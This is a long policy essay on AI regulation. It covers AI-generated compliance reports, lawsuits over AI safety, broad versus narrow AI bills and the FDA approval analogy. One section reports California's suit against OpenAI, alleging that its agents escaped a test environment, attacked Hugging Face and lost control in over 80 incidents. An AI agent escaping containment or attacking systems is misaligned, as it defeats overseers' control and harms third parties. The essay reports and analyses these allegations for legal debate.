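It has become harder to tell whether anyone reads the paperwork, because AI can now write it. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, describes a hypothetical housing agency that uses AI to write unusually detailed replies to comments. The agency appears to comply perfectly, although no official has read even the best comments in full. A company could produce a 600-page safety report in the same way, and a regulator could have another AI summarise it. The length of a report, once weak evidence that somebody had done some work, is now hardly evidence at all. It would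 be more useful to make the company answer follow-up questions or repeat one of its tests while an official watches.

Environmental review went most wrong in letting outsiders reopen completed reviews, a problem the AI laws in force largely avoid. But the threat of a challenge also did some good. Bagley cites research which found that the environmental act made agencies take the environment seriously, and they might have been less diligent if nobody could have sued. A sensible compromise would allow one challenge within a short period and follow *Seven County*, so that a flawed report is improved but doesn't by itself halt the model.

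The same compromise would suit disputes over an evaluator's time and access under Anthropic's proposed framework. A regulator might still need to halt a release when a company refuses access altogether, because the tests that were never run might have revealed a danger. But if the dispute is over whether three weeks of access should have been four, the company could settle it by granting the extra week while the model stays in use.

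### When nobody knows the right standard

Defenders of reporting have a good answer to the charge that it is empty, which is that regulators need the information to set a good standard. Regulators know roughly how much lead in drinking water is too much, but they don't know which test results show that a frontier model is too dangerous to release. Any standard they set now would probably be wrong. Reports let them see which tests companies run, what the tests miss and which incidents follow. Selbst lists this learning as one purpose of impact assessments, which leave a record that policymakers can use later. Amodei gave the same reason when he supported disclosure laws, before he asked for mandatory tests.

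The argument is convincing, but it justifies only reports that somebody can learn from. If each company chooses its own tests and its own definition of "catastrophic", a regulator with five reports may be unable to tell which model is riskiest. The government also has to act on what it learns. Hartzog and colleagues note that a federal agency asked in 2023 whether accountability practices could have any meaningful effect without legal standards and enforceable limits on risk, and they answer no. That seems too strong, since customers, journalists and rival laboratories can learn about dangers from a report even if no law sets a limit. But they will have been right if a government is still collecting reports in ten years and still has no view on what counts as too dangerous.

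One way to prevent this would be to set a deadline for the regulator to propose a standard or explain publicly why it can't. The regulator would then have to get the standard through notice and comment, White House review and the courts, and Bagley's argument starts to help it at those stages.

### Fewer burdens on the regulator

Bagley mentions AI only briefly, in a list of technologies that were barely present two decades earlier. He argues that a government with a bias towards inaction will respond too slowly to the risks these technologies bring. Someone who cites him against AI regulation in general has therefore misread him. He wants agencies to be able to regulate more easily, and he criticizes the procedures that companies use to stop them.

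Those procedures would give AI companies a considerable advantage. A company that dislikes a testing rule can sue because complying costs money, which is a concrete injury. Someone who thinks the rule is too weak may not get a hearing. Bagley describes a case in which a group representing drivers challenged a federal safety standard as too lax, and the court dismissed the case because the added risk to any driver was too small and speculative. A citizen who complained that a lax AI rule slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe would face the same difficulty. The regulator would thus face lawsuits from only one side, and could expect fewer of them if it weakened the rule.

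Dickinson, a legal scholar who accepts much of this diagnosis, draws the opposite conclusion in *Law Proofing the Future*. Because rulemaking is so slow, he expects agencies to fall back on informal guidance and individual enforcement, which are less transparent and less accountable to the public. He also expects any detailed rules they issue to go out of date quickly. Instead of repairing agencies, as Bagley would, he would mostly avoid giving them the job and rely on general law, such as the rules on fraud and compensation for injury, which judges can adapt case by case. This approach works best for harms that happen often enough to produce cases, and is much less reassuring for harms too severe to allow even once.

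Like vetoes in a legislature, these procedures protect the default outcome, so they would hurt a company waiting for a licence. An AI company that expects to need a licence should want its regulator to face as few procedures as possible.

There is a serious argument for keeping some of the hurdles. According to another Niskanen Center piece, although procedure has thwarted presidents of both parties, the executive is sometimes constrained too little, and many people now see presidential power as an autocratic threat. An agency that could block an AI model quickly, with little explanation and no appeal, could also punish a company whose chief executive had displeased the president. Bagley answered a version of this worry in 2019 by saying that administrative law would outlast President Trump, but Trump's return to office weakens that answer.

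Procedure can also protect regulation. Courts repeatedly stopped the first Trump administration from suspending Obama-era rules because agencies had skipped required steps, and the same steps would make it harder for a later government to drop an AI safety rule quickly. Bagley replies that an agency can make a rule ineffective by not enforcing it, and courts rarely review decisions not to enforce.

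His case is strongest for general rules, such as a standard test that every large developer must run, because a slow process mainly benefits whoever can pay for the most lawyers and comments. It is weaker for an order that singles out one company's model, where written reasons and a quick appeal to a judge would add little work for the regulator and make the power much harder to abuse.

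## Should private lawsuits enforce AI safety rules?

Courts can protect an AI company from an official who abuses power, but they can also enforce safety rules against the company. Lawmakers have to decide who may sue to enforce those rules. California's environmental review law lets almost anyone sue, and abundance writers blame those suits for much of the state's failure to build.

### Why abundance writers distrust litigation

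In *Adversarial Legalism* (2001), the political scientist Robert Kagan gave that name to the American habit of governing through lawsuits. Opposing parties and their lawyers shape and carry out policy by fighting over it in court, while other rich countries leave more of the work to officials. In his account, Americans wanted government to do more for them but did not trust anyone in it with much power, so they let citizens sue instead. Such disputes are expensive and unpredictable, and hardly any decision is final. In one of Kagan's examples, the Port of Oakland wanted to deepen its harbour for larger container ships in the 1980s, but fights over where to dump the mud delayed the work for years. Fukuyama borrowed Kagan's term for his account of American decay.

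A suit under California's environmental review law claims that an agency's study left out or played down some effect of a project. The challenger doesn't have to show that the project has injured anyone. If the judge agrees that the study is flawed, the judge can suspend the agency's approval of the project until the agency corrects it. Challengers can often recover legal fees if they win, and they seldom have to pay the developer for the delay if they lose.

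The challenge to the University of California's plan to house about 1,100 students at People's Park in Berkeley is an extreme example of a lawsuit over environmental review. In 2023 an appeals court faulted the university for not studying the noise that student parties might make. The legislature then passed a law under which residents' noise does not count as an environmental effect, and the state's supreme court ruled for the university in 2024. In June 2025 California exempted most apartment buildings in existing urban areas from environmental review, which also removed the grounds for suing over it.

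### Stopping a project and paying for an injury

In a suit for damages, the plaintiff has to show an injury, and usually also that the defendant caused it through carelessness or a defective product. The defendant can carry on with its business while the case proceeds.

Suppose a lawsuit would halt a building project for two years and cost the developer $10 million in interest and higher building costs, even if the developer wins. The developer would pay nearly $10 million to settle, even if the challenger had only a 5 per cent chance of winning. If the challenger instead sued for $10 million in damages with the same chance of winning, the claim would be worth about $500,000, plus whatever the developer would save on lawyers. A weak case is therefore worth much more when filing it stops the project than when the plaintiff has to win first.

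The vetocracy critique is therefore mainly an argument against lawsuits that block a project in advance over a procedural fault. It applies less to lawsuits for compensation, although Kagan's complaints about expense and unpredictability apply to those too. Fear of damages can also make a company drop a good product.

Many lawsuits ask for both money and a change in behaviour. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) describes a Californian who says that OpenAI nearly caused his death. He wants damages and an order for safeguards to protect other users. The plaintiff in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* wants a judge to stop OpenAI from providing therapy through ChatGPT. An order like that would restrict the product for everyone, so it deserves more scrutiny than damages for one victim. But both plaintiffs say that ChatGPT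 has already harmed them, a claim that the opponents of the student housing did not have to make.

### Who may sue under AI laws

California's and New York's frontier safety laws leave it to each state's Attorney General to seek penalties from developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 lets employees sue if they face retaliation for reporting dangers, but members of the public can't sue a company because they think its safety framework is inadequate. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) criticised California for trading away liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

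California does allow private lawsuits over companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53, requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and damages equal to their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

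At these minimum damages, an operator that left out the reminder for 50,000 minors would owe at least $50 million if each of them could prove an injury from one violation. By comparison, the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53, a law about catastrophes, is $1 million. The need to prove an injury should keep most of the 50,000 out of court, and it prevents a stranger from suing merely over the operator's poor paperwork.

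Congress has considered a broader right to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people could sue a developer over a defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise about what the system does. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue too. Senator Marsha Blackburn included similar rights to sue in a much larger AI bill she circulated in draft in 2026. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025, by contrast, would protect developers from many suits over errors that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with their AI, as long as the developers publish enough about how the AI works. None of these bills appears to have become law.

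| Law or bill | Who can sue | What they have to show | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's environmental review law | Almost anyone who objected in time | A fault in the study | Loss of the approval until the agency corrects the fault |
| SB 53 | The Attorney General (employees for retaliation) | A broken duty | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The Attorney General | A broken duty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
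| SB 243 | People whom a violation has injured | A violation and an injury | Damages, an injunction and legal fees |
| AI LEAD Act (proposal) | Injured people; federal and state attorneys general | Harm from a defective system | Damages, among other remedies |

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that were not written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law of public nuisance lets officials act against conduct, such as a factory giving off fumes, that interferes with rights a whole community shares.

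Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with models. He also alleges that it tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could escape from, and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped, while assuring the public that its experiments were strictly controlled. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he further alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

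An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also reports that the company says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI can fairly object to Bonta's choice of defendant because other laboratories have the same problem, but this objection doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people.

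California's lawsuit against OpenAI is at an early stage. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported on 23 November only that Attorney General Bonta had explained the suit in his newsletter, and no judge appears to have ruled on it since.

The possible penalties depend on what the court counts as a violation. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be:

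$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000$$

California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a business deceived. On that basis, misleading a million customers could cost each defendant up to $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The injunction Bonta seeks could matter more than the money. It would require OpenAI to end the alleged practices and remove the danger, and the judge may have to decide how isolated a test environment must be or how closely staff must watch it. A suit over past harm could then restrain future research, much as a regulator would, and a strict order might delay new models. Even so, the case would be a poor example of vetocracy, because one elected official brought it, and only after an attack.

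The suit also shows a weakness of narrow AI laws. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Scott Wiener thinks Newsom should not have vetoed SB 1047, which had a standard written for AI. Despite the veto, OpenAI still faces legal uncertainty, because it now has to defend itself under older laws whose application to an escaped AI agent is much harder to predict.

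### When officials fail to act

The best argument for private suits is that officials may not enforce the rules. A company can lobby an agency for years, and an Attorney General may not want to sue one of the state's largest employers. If the law lets victims sue, they don't need permission from either. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over evidence before trial. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, so even a public investigator may need a lawsuit to find out what happened.

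Dickinson supports his case for relying on general law with the example of lifts, which frightened people when they were new. Judges asked whether the builder had used suitable materials and reasonable care, roughly what they would have asked about anything else. Legislators, by contrast, wrote detailed rules. Minnesota, for example, required licensed lift attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

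AI makes fault harder to prove. If a driverless car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the cause might be the code, the training data or several systems interacting, and perhaps nobody can say which. Dickinson replies that courts have dealt with similar problems. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, a judge can presume carelessness when that kind of accident normally happens only if someone was careless. Litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars went ahead even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the exact software fault. Courts could also make developers pay for physical injuries without proof of fault.

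Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, shares Dickinson's fear that industry will capture regulators but expects much less from courts. Victims may never learn that an AI system harmed them. Those who do must show a concrete injury that the law recognises, which is difficult when a system harms very many people slightly. They must also prove what caused the injury. Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from suits over what other people post, may also block some claims. Sharma would instead license AI engineers, as states license doctors, but that would add another permission requirement for building things.

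Dickinson is more convincing about cars and medical devices, where somebody is hurt and knows it. Sharma has the better argument about small, scattered harms, but some of the obstacles she describes are rules that lawmakers can change. For example, SB 243 sets minimum damages, which make it worth suing over a small injury.

Making it easier to sue also makes it easier to file weak claims in the hope of a quick settlement. A right to recover legal fees encourages both weak and strong claims. Courts may also disagree about the same model. At least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT before California filed its case about the hack. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that Florida's complaint contains ten claims, including two for product liability. A Florida court could decide that ChatGPT is a defective product while another state's court decides that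 it is a service, to which different rules apply. Appeals would settle some of these disagreements, but probably not for years.

Lawmakers could reduce these problems while still allowing private lawsuits. The federal Clean Water Act generally makes citizens give officials 60 days' notice before suing a polluter, and bars the suit if the government is already pursuing the case diligently. An AI law could similarly give the Attorney General the first chance to act and let private plaintiffs go ahead only if the office did nothing. Requiring an injury, as SB 243 does, would also be sensible.

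### Harms too large for anyone to pay

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety regulation and gave four considerations for choosing between them. Liability gives a company a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, while regulation specifies the required precautions in advance.

Liability works better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than officials do. It also tends to cost less to administer, because courts get involved only after an accident, while regulators have to supervise careful companies too. Regulation works better when a company might escape a lawsuit or could cause more harm than its assets would cover.

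AI developers know more about their models than officials do, but they don't know everything, since OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that its agents had escaped. Liability weakens in proportion to the chance that a company escapes suit. If victims sue successfully for only a quarter of the harm, the company has a reason to spend only about a quarter of what it should on prevention.

For the worst risks, the limit on what a company can pay is a much larger problem. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss is:

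$$0.01 \times \$10\ \text{trillion} = \$100\ \text{billion}$$

If its developer is worth $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, however much a court awards. Its expected liability is:

$$0.01 \times \$100\ \text{billion} = \$1\ \text{billion}$$

Suppose the developer could remove the risk by spending $5 billion. Society would gain $100 billion, but the developer would save only $1 billion in expected liability, so it would not buy the precaution if it cared only about money. Even a developer worth $1 trillion would face only a tenth of the expected loss. A regulator that knew about the precaution could require it. Compulsory insurance would help a little, because an insurer has a reason to inspect the company, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion either.

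In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making liability more effective by having courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals that a developer was risking a catastrophe. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a $50 million accident. If the developer could lose its whole $100 billion over that accident, its expected liability would be $20 billion, and the $5 billion precaution would be worth buying.

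But the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution will seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If the harm were $50 million and punitive damages were nine times that, the developer would pay $500 million. A 20 per cent chance of paying that amount adds only $100 million to its expected liability, so it would again choose not to spend the $5 billion.

Shavell concluded that society should generally use both lawsuits and regulation. He did not think complying with a regulation should automatically protect a company from lawsuits, because the company would then have no reason to take useful precautions that the regulator had missed. For frontier AI, this means letting injured people sue for harms that a developer can afford to pay for, and relying on safety rules to prevent harms that it can't.

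## Do AI bills with many purposes work worse than narrow ones?

A legislator who wants both lawsuits and safety rules can put them in one bill, then add child protection or copyright to win more votes. Ezra Klein thinks liberals too often load one law or project with so many goals and conditions that it may achieve none of them, a habit he calls "everything-bagel liberalism." He was writing about housing and computer chips, but several AI bills that Congress considered in 2026 fit the description.

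### An apartment building and a chip factory

Klein (2023), in *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism*, describes Tahanan, a building of 145 studio apartments for chronically homeless people in San Francisco. It took three years and cost less than $400,000 per apartment, while affordable projects in the city typically took six years or longer and their costs had reached $600,000 to $700,000 per home.

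SB 35, the state law that removes local discretion over some affordable housing, allowed the Tahanan housing project to get planning approval in four months. Charles and Helen Schwab then gave $50 million on condition that the building met limits on time and cost. Because this money was private, the developer avoided many rules attached to public money. One city ordinance steers publicly funded work to contractors with under $7 million in annual revenue, although larger firms are often better at finishing on time. The developer estimated that requirements like this could add six to nine months and millions of dollars. The Mayor's Office of Disability also reviews publicly funded buildings, which must already meet federal disability law. If it finds at the end that every door threshold is two centimetres off, residents may wait another couple of months to move in.

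Tahanan is an imperfect test of Klein's argument because it also used factory-built apartments, which angered some local unions, and because a studio is cheaper to build than a family home. Even a nine-month delay would explain only a quarter of a three-year gap. But Klein argues that the rules do their damage by accumulating, so no single rule has to explain the whole gap.

His other case is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which offered $39 billion to companies building semiconductor factories in the United States. An industry group estimated that building and running a factory there costs about 30 per cent more over ten years than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. In its February 2023 guidelines, the Commerce Department still asked applicants about child care, supplier diversity, climate plans and investment in local transit and schools.

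Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, told Klein that these "nudges" would help the factories succeed. A new factory would need 7,000 to 9,000 workers, and hardly anyone in the building trades was unemployed, so companies would have to attract women to construction and think about child care. Her answer is convincing for child care but less so for investment in local schools. Klein did not expect the child-care condition to make the programme fail. The Taiwanese company TSMC began volume production in Arizona in late 2024, but that doesn't show how much the conditions added to the cost.

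### Biden's order on AI

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the first major American attempt to deal with most of AI's problems at once. Its main provision on frontier AI required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report their plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. The order also covered competition, visas for skilled workers, jobs, discrimination, privacy, health care and the government's own use of AI.

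This was a mild case by Klein's standard because most of the extra work fell to federal agencies. Developers did not have to satisfy the parts on jobs or discrimination before releasing a model.

The breadth of Biden's AI order may have hurt it politically. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and President Trump revoked all of it on 20 January 2025, including the reporting requirement for frontier models. A narrower order would have given him less to campaign against, though a president can revoke a narrow order just as easily. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after the order, survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This is some evidence that the new administration objected less to testing models than to other parts of the order.

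### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 had one main purpose, to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, medical care or a place at school. It was broad in a different way, because it applied to the organisations that used these systems as well as to the developers. Both had to take reasonable care, and the law also called for risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments.

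Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session they only postponed the law to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law as unconstitutional. A federal magistrate judge stayed its enforcement on 27 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the challenge, according to Enterprise DNA, an AI training company.

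Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, so the original law never applied. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps requirements on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though LawFuel notes that enforcement depends on rules the Attorney General still had to write.

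Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) links the rewrite of the state's AI law to criticism from the governor and the federal government that the original was too broad. The original was broad in whom it covered, which is easy to confuse with having too many purposes. Any employer, landlord or hospital that used a covered system had a reason to oppose the law. Even a bill about a single risk can cover too many organizations, and a bill with ten purposes can avoid this by applying only to the five largest AI developers.

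### Broad and narrow bills in Congress

Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act had 17 titles. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, one would keep advanced AI systems off the market until their developers complied with a federal evaluation programme. Others would end Section 230, tighten copyright law, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, and require audits for bias against conservatives. *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, objected that some of the child-safety provisions had little to do with AI.

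In June the White House was negotiating a deal with senators under which Congress would override state AI laws for three years and, in return, pass the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, which covers digital copies of people's voices and faces. Blackburn was leading work on the text. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that free speech groups objected. On 29 June the House passed a standalone package of children's online safety measures. *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that differences with the Senate's versions left the package's future unclear.

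The Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, was another broad package. Going by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, only three of its 45 sections after the title contain the main safety duties for AI companies. Another 22 cover education and work, including a requirement that employers say when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. The rest range from penalties for fraud to a study of liquid cooling in data centres.

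On 23 July the same six sponsors introduced the part about catastrophic risk as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. This is probably about as close as Congress will come to testing a narrow bill against a broad one. One sponsor, Scott Peters, called the new bill "targeted", and another, Suhas Subramanyam, said Congress needed a bill that could pass (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Within a week, Trahan's office published praise from what it called a broad coalition. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* still showed the bill in committee in September, and it does not appear to have become law since.

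Other narrow bills did no better. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 30 September Senator Ted Cruz blocked a Blackburn bill that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes, a subject her big package had also covered (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

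Cruz was also trying to negotiate a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. A Senate draft that month combined a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and a provision overriding state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

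Congress held up both broad and narrow AI bills in 2026. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) points to Trump's opposition to regulation, which is a simpler explanation than the bills' breadth. Narrowing a bill does little to get it past a president who opposes its main purpose.

### Why some safety bills became law

The state laws also suggest that narrowness matters less than it first seems. SB 1047 and SB 53 were equally narrow, yet Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second, which imposed lighter duties and had Anthropic's endorsement. New York's RAISE Act was narrow from the start too, but it became law only after the governor negotiated lighter duties. This history fits CSIS's finding that the successful state bills mostly mirrored what companies already did.

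Timing probably mattered too. By September 2025 the Senate had voted down a moratorium on state AI laws and California had spent another year studying frontier AI, so Newsom had less reason to wait. The effect of timing is hard to separate from that of industry support, which also changed between his veto and his signature.

Very broad AI laws can pass. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers hiring software, medical devices and police use of facial recognition as well as the most capable models. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, but that November the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for "high-risk" systems by up to sixteen months. Those rules, like Colorado's first law, apply to a large number of organisations.

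A narrow scope may therefore do more to make a law easy to comply with than to help it pass. A frontier AI law applies to a handful of rich companies that already employ safety staff, while an employer that buys hiring software may not know how the software works. Colorado has no compliance record to compare, because nobody ever had to comply with its original law.

### Buying votes with extra provisions

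Supporters of broad bills can reply to Klein that adding provisions for authors, parents and workers wins votes that the safety rules would not attract by themselves. These groups already have organisations that can campaign for a bill, while a narrow bill about a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims to campaign for it.

Suppose a safety bill has 48 votes in the Senate and needs 60 to overcome a filibuster. Adding child protection rules would win 16 senators and lose 2, so the bill would have 62 votes and could pass. If adding copyright rules then won 3 senators and lost 6, the bill would have 59 votes and fail. An addition therefore helps a bill pass only if it wins more votes than it loses, and a sponsor may not know in advance which additions will.

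Blackburn's draft is good evidence that extra provisions attract allies. Its supporters included AI safety groups, the Authors Guild, the music-rights organisation BMI and a committee of Concerned Women for America, according to the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. Two of the safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, opposed the Great American AI Act because it overrode state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Both supported Blackburn's bill despite its 17 titles, so the number of purposes was evidently not their main concern. But endorsements from interest groups don't guarantee votes in Congress, and Blackburn's package does not appear to have passed either chamber.

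The reply also doesn't cover everything Klein complained about. The Commerce Department asked chip companies for child-care plans seven months after Congress passed the CHIPS Act, so that condition can't have won the act any votes. Conditions that officials add after a law passes need another justification, such as Raimondo's claim that the factories would fail without them.

### Which additions cause delay

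Klein's complaint is about projects that have to satisfy one condition after another, and a long bill doesn't necessarily create such conditions. A company can usually handle an added goal through work it is already doing if the goal applies to it at the same moment, and for the same risk, as an existing requirement. An addition is most likely to cause delay if it creates a separate condition the company must meet before going ahead. If it applies to somebody else and nobody has to wait for it, it may lose the bill votes but won't slow a release.

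| Addition | Whom it binds | Does it serve the main purpose? | What has to wait for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection (Great American AI Act) | AI companies | Yes | Nothing |
| AI layoff notices (Great American AI Act) | Employers | No | No model release |
| Public computing (SB 53) | The state | No | Nothing |
| Audits for political bias (Blackburn's draft) | AI companies | No | Nothing, according to the summary |
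| Child-care plans (CHIPS guidelines) | Chip companies | Arguably | The subsidy, in practice |
| Extra disability review (San Francisco) | Housing developers | No | Residents moving in |

By this test, most of the Great American AI Act's 45 sections would not delay a model, though they do raise concerns about whether the bill can pass and whether agencies have the staff to carry it out. A much shorter bill could be worse for developers if it required separate approvals for catastrophic risk, copyright and political bias.

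The hardest part of the test is deciding what counts as the same risk. Raimondo could argue that child care was part of building a factory, and a supporter of Blackburn's draft could argue that a politically biased model is unsafe. Asking what would happen if lawmakers enforced the addition separately can help. A model that may help someone make a biological weapon has to be checked before release, because a later check could come too late. An auditor can look for political bias after release, and the company can then correct it.

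## Does the case against slow drug approval count against testing AI before release?

In the United States, a drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In May 2026 the White House was considering something similar for AI. Kevin Hassett, who directs the president's National Economic Council, compared the plan to the way the FDA evaluates drugs (Federal News Network, *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*, 2026). He wanted companies to release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (quoted in stephenvantran.pages.dev, 2026). Some economists think the FDA's caution has caused more deaths than it has prevented, so they would take Hassett's comparison as a warning against the plan.

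### Why a drug regulator prefers to wait

An FDA reviewer can make the mistake of approving a harmful drug or of holding back a good one. Patients injured by a harmful drug appear on television and prompt congressional hearings. Patients who die while a good drug awaits approval usually die of a disease they already had, and their families may never hear of the drug. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who runs the blog Marginal Revolution with Cowen, says these patients fill an "invisible graveyard". *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, from a website he helped write, concludes that officials guard too much against the first mistake and too little against the second.

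Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, says his team was ready to recommend approving genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor found the evidence compelling but would not sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". The agency approved the insulin about a month later, so the story is better evidence that officials have an incentive to delay than that delay does harm.

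*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* also argues that the mistake of approving a bad drug tends to correct itself, unlike the mistake of delaying a good one. A bad drug makes people ill, doctors notice, and the company withdraws it, whereas a delay produces no such signal. The argument partly applies to AI. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

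Drug companies know which of their products the FDA has delayed, but they seldom criticize the agency in public because it will judge their next product. AI developers who had to go back to the same regulator several times a year might keep quiet about delays too.

### What Peltzman measured

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of the harm caused by this caution, focusing on the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies had needed to show since 1938 that a new drug was safe, and the 1962 law also made them prove that it worked. It ended a rule that approved applications automatically unless the FDA objected by a deadline, which Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* gives as seven months.

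Peltzman found that companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the earlier years to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and used sales and prices to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients. He then looked for the law's main expected benefit, fewer useless drugs. He assumed that doctors and patients eventually give up on a drug that doesn't work, so its sales should fall. Sales of new drugs held up about equally well before and after 1962, which suggested to him that the law had kept out few useless ones.

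According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman concluded that the law had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one. He put the net cost, in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented, at $300 million to $400 million a year. He thought this outweighed the benefit of two extra years of testing that averted a disaster like thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

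The fall in new drugs is hard to dismiss because it was so sudden. The yearly average was between 39 and 44 in each four-year period before the law, and 17 in the first one after it. The law may not explain the whole fall, though. Economists who later compared the United States with Britain found that drug research had become less productive in both countries, with a steeper decline in the United States.

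Peltzman's finding about useless drugs is weaker. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) commented on the study in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, and Reason had already predicted that defenders of the law would question whether consumers can judge a drug's effectiveness. The question is fair, because the FDA re-examined 3,443 products it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962 and by 1984 had found 1,051 of them ineffective. People had been buying many of these for years.

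The study is often a poor guide to AI because it is mainly about making companies prove that a product works, and nobody in this debate wants a company to prove that its chatbot is useful before releasing it. A safety test for AI is closer to the 1938 law, which was enough for the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey to keep thalidomide off the American market. The end of automatic approval is more relevant, because an AI regulator without a deadline could also hold up a product by not answering.

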